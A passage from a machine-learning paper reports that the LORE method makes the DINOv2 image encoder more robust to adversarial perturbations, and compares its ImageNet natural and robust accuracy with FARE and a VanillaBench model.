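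LORE also works on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. With a fixed ImageNet classification layer and training perturbations of up to 8/255, LORE reached 80.5% natural accuracy and 48.5% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 69.4% and 44.1% for FARE. The most robust ImageNet model in VanillaBench has slightly lower natural accuracy, 78.80%, and much higher robust accuracy, 62.12%. However, LORE fine-tuned the encoder without labels, and other tasks can share the result.
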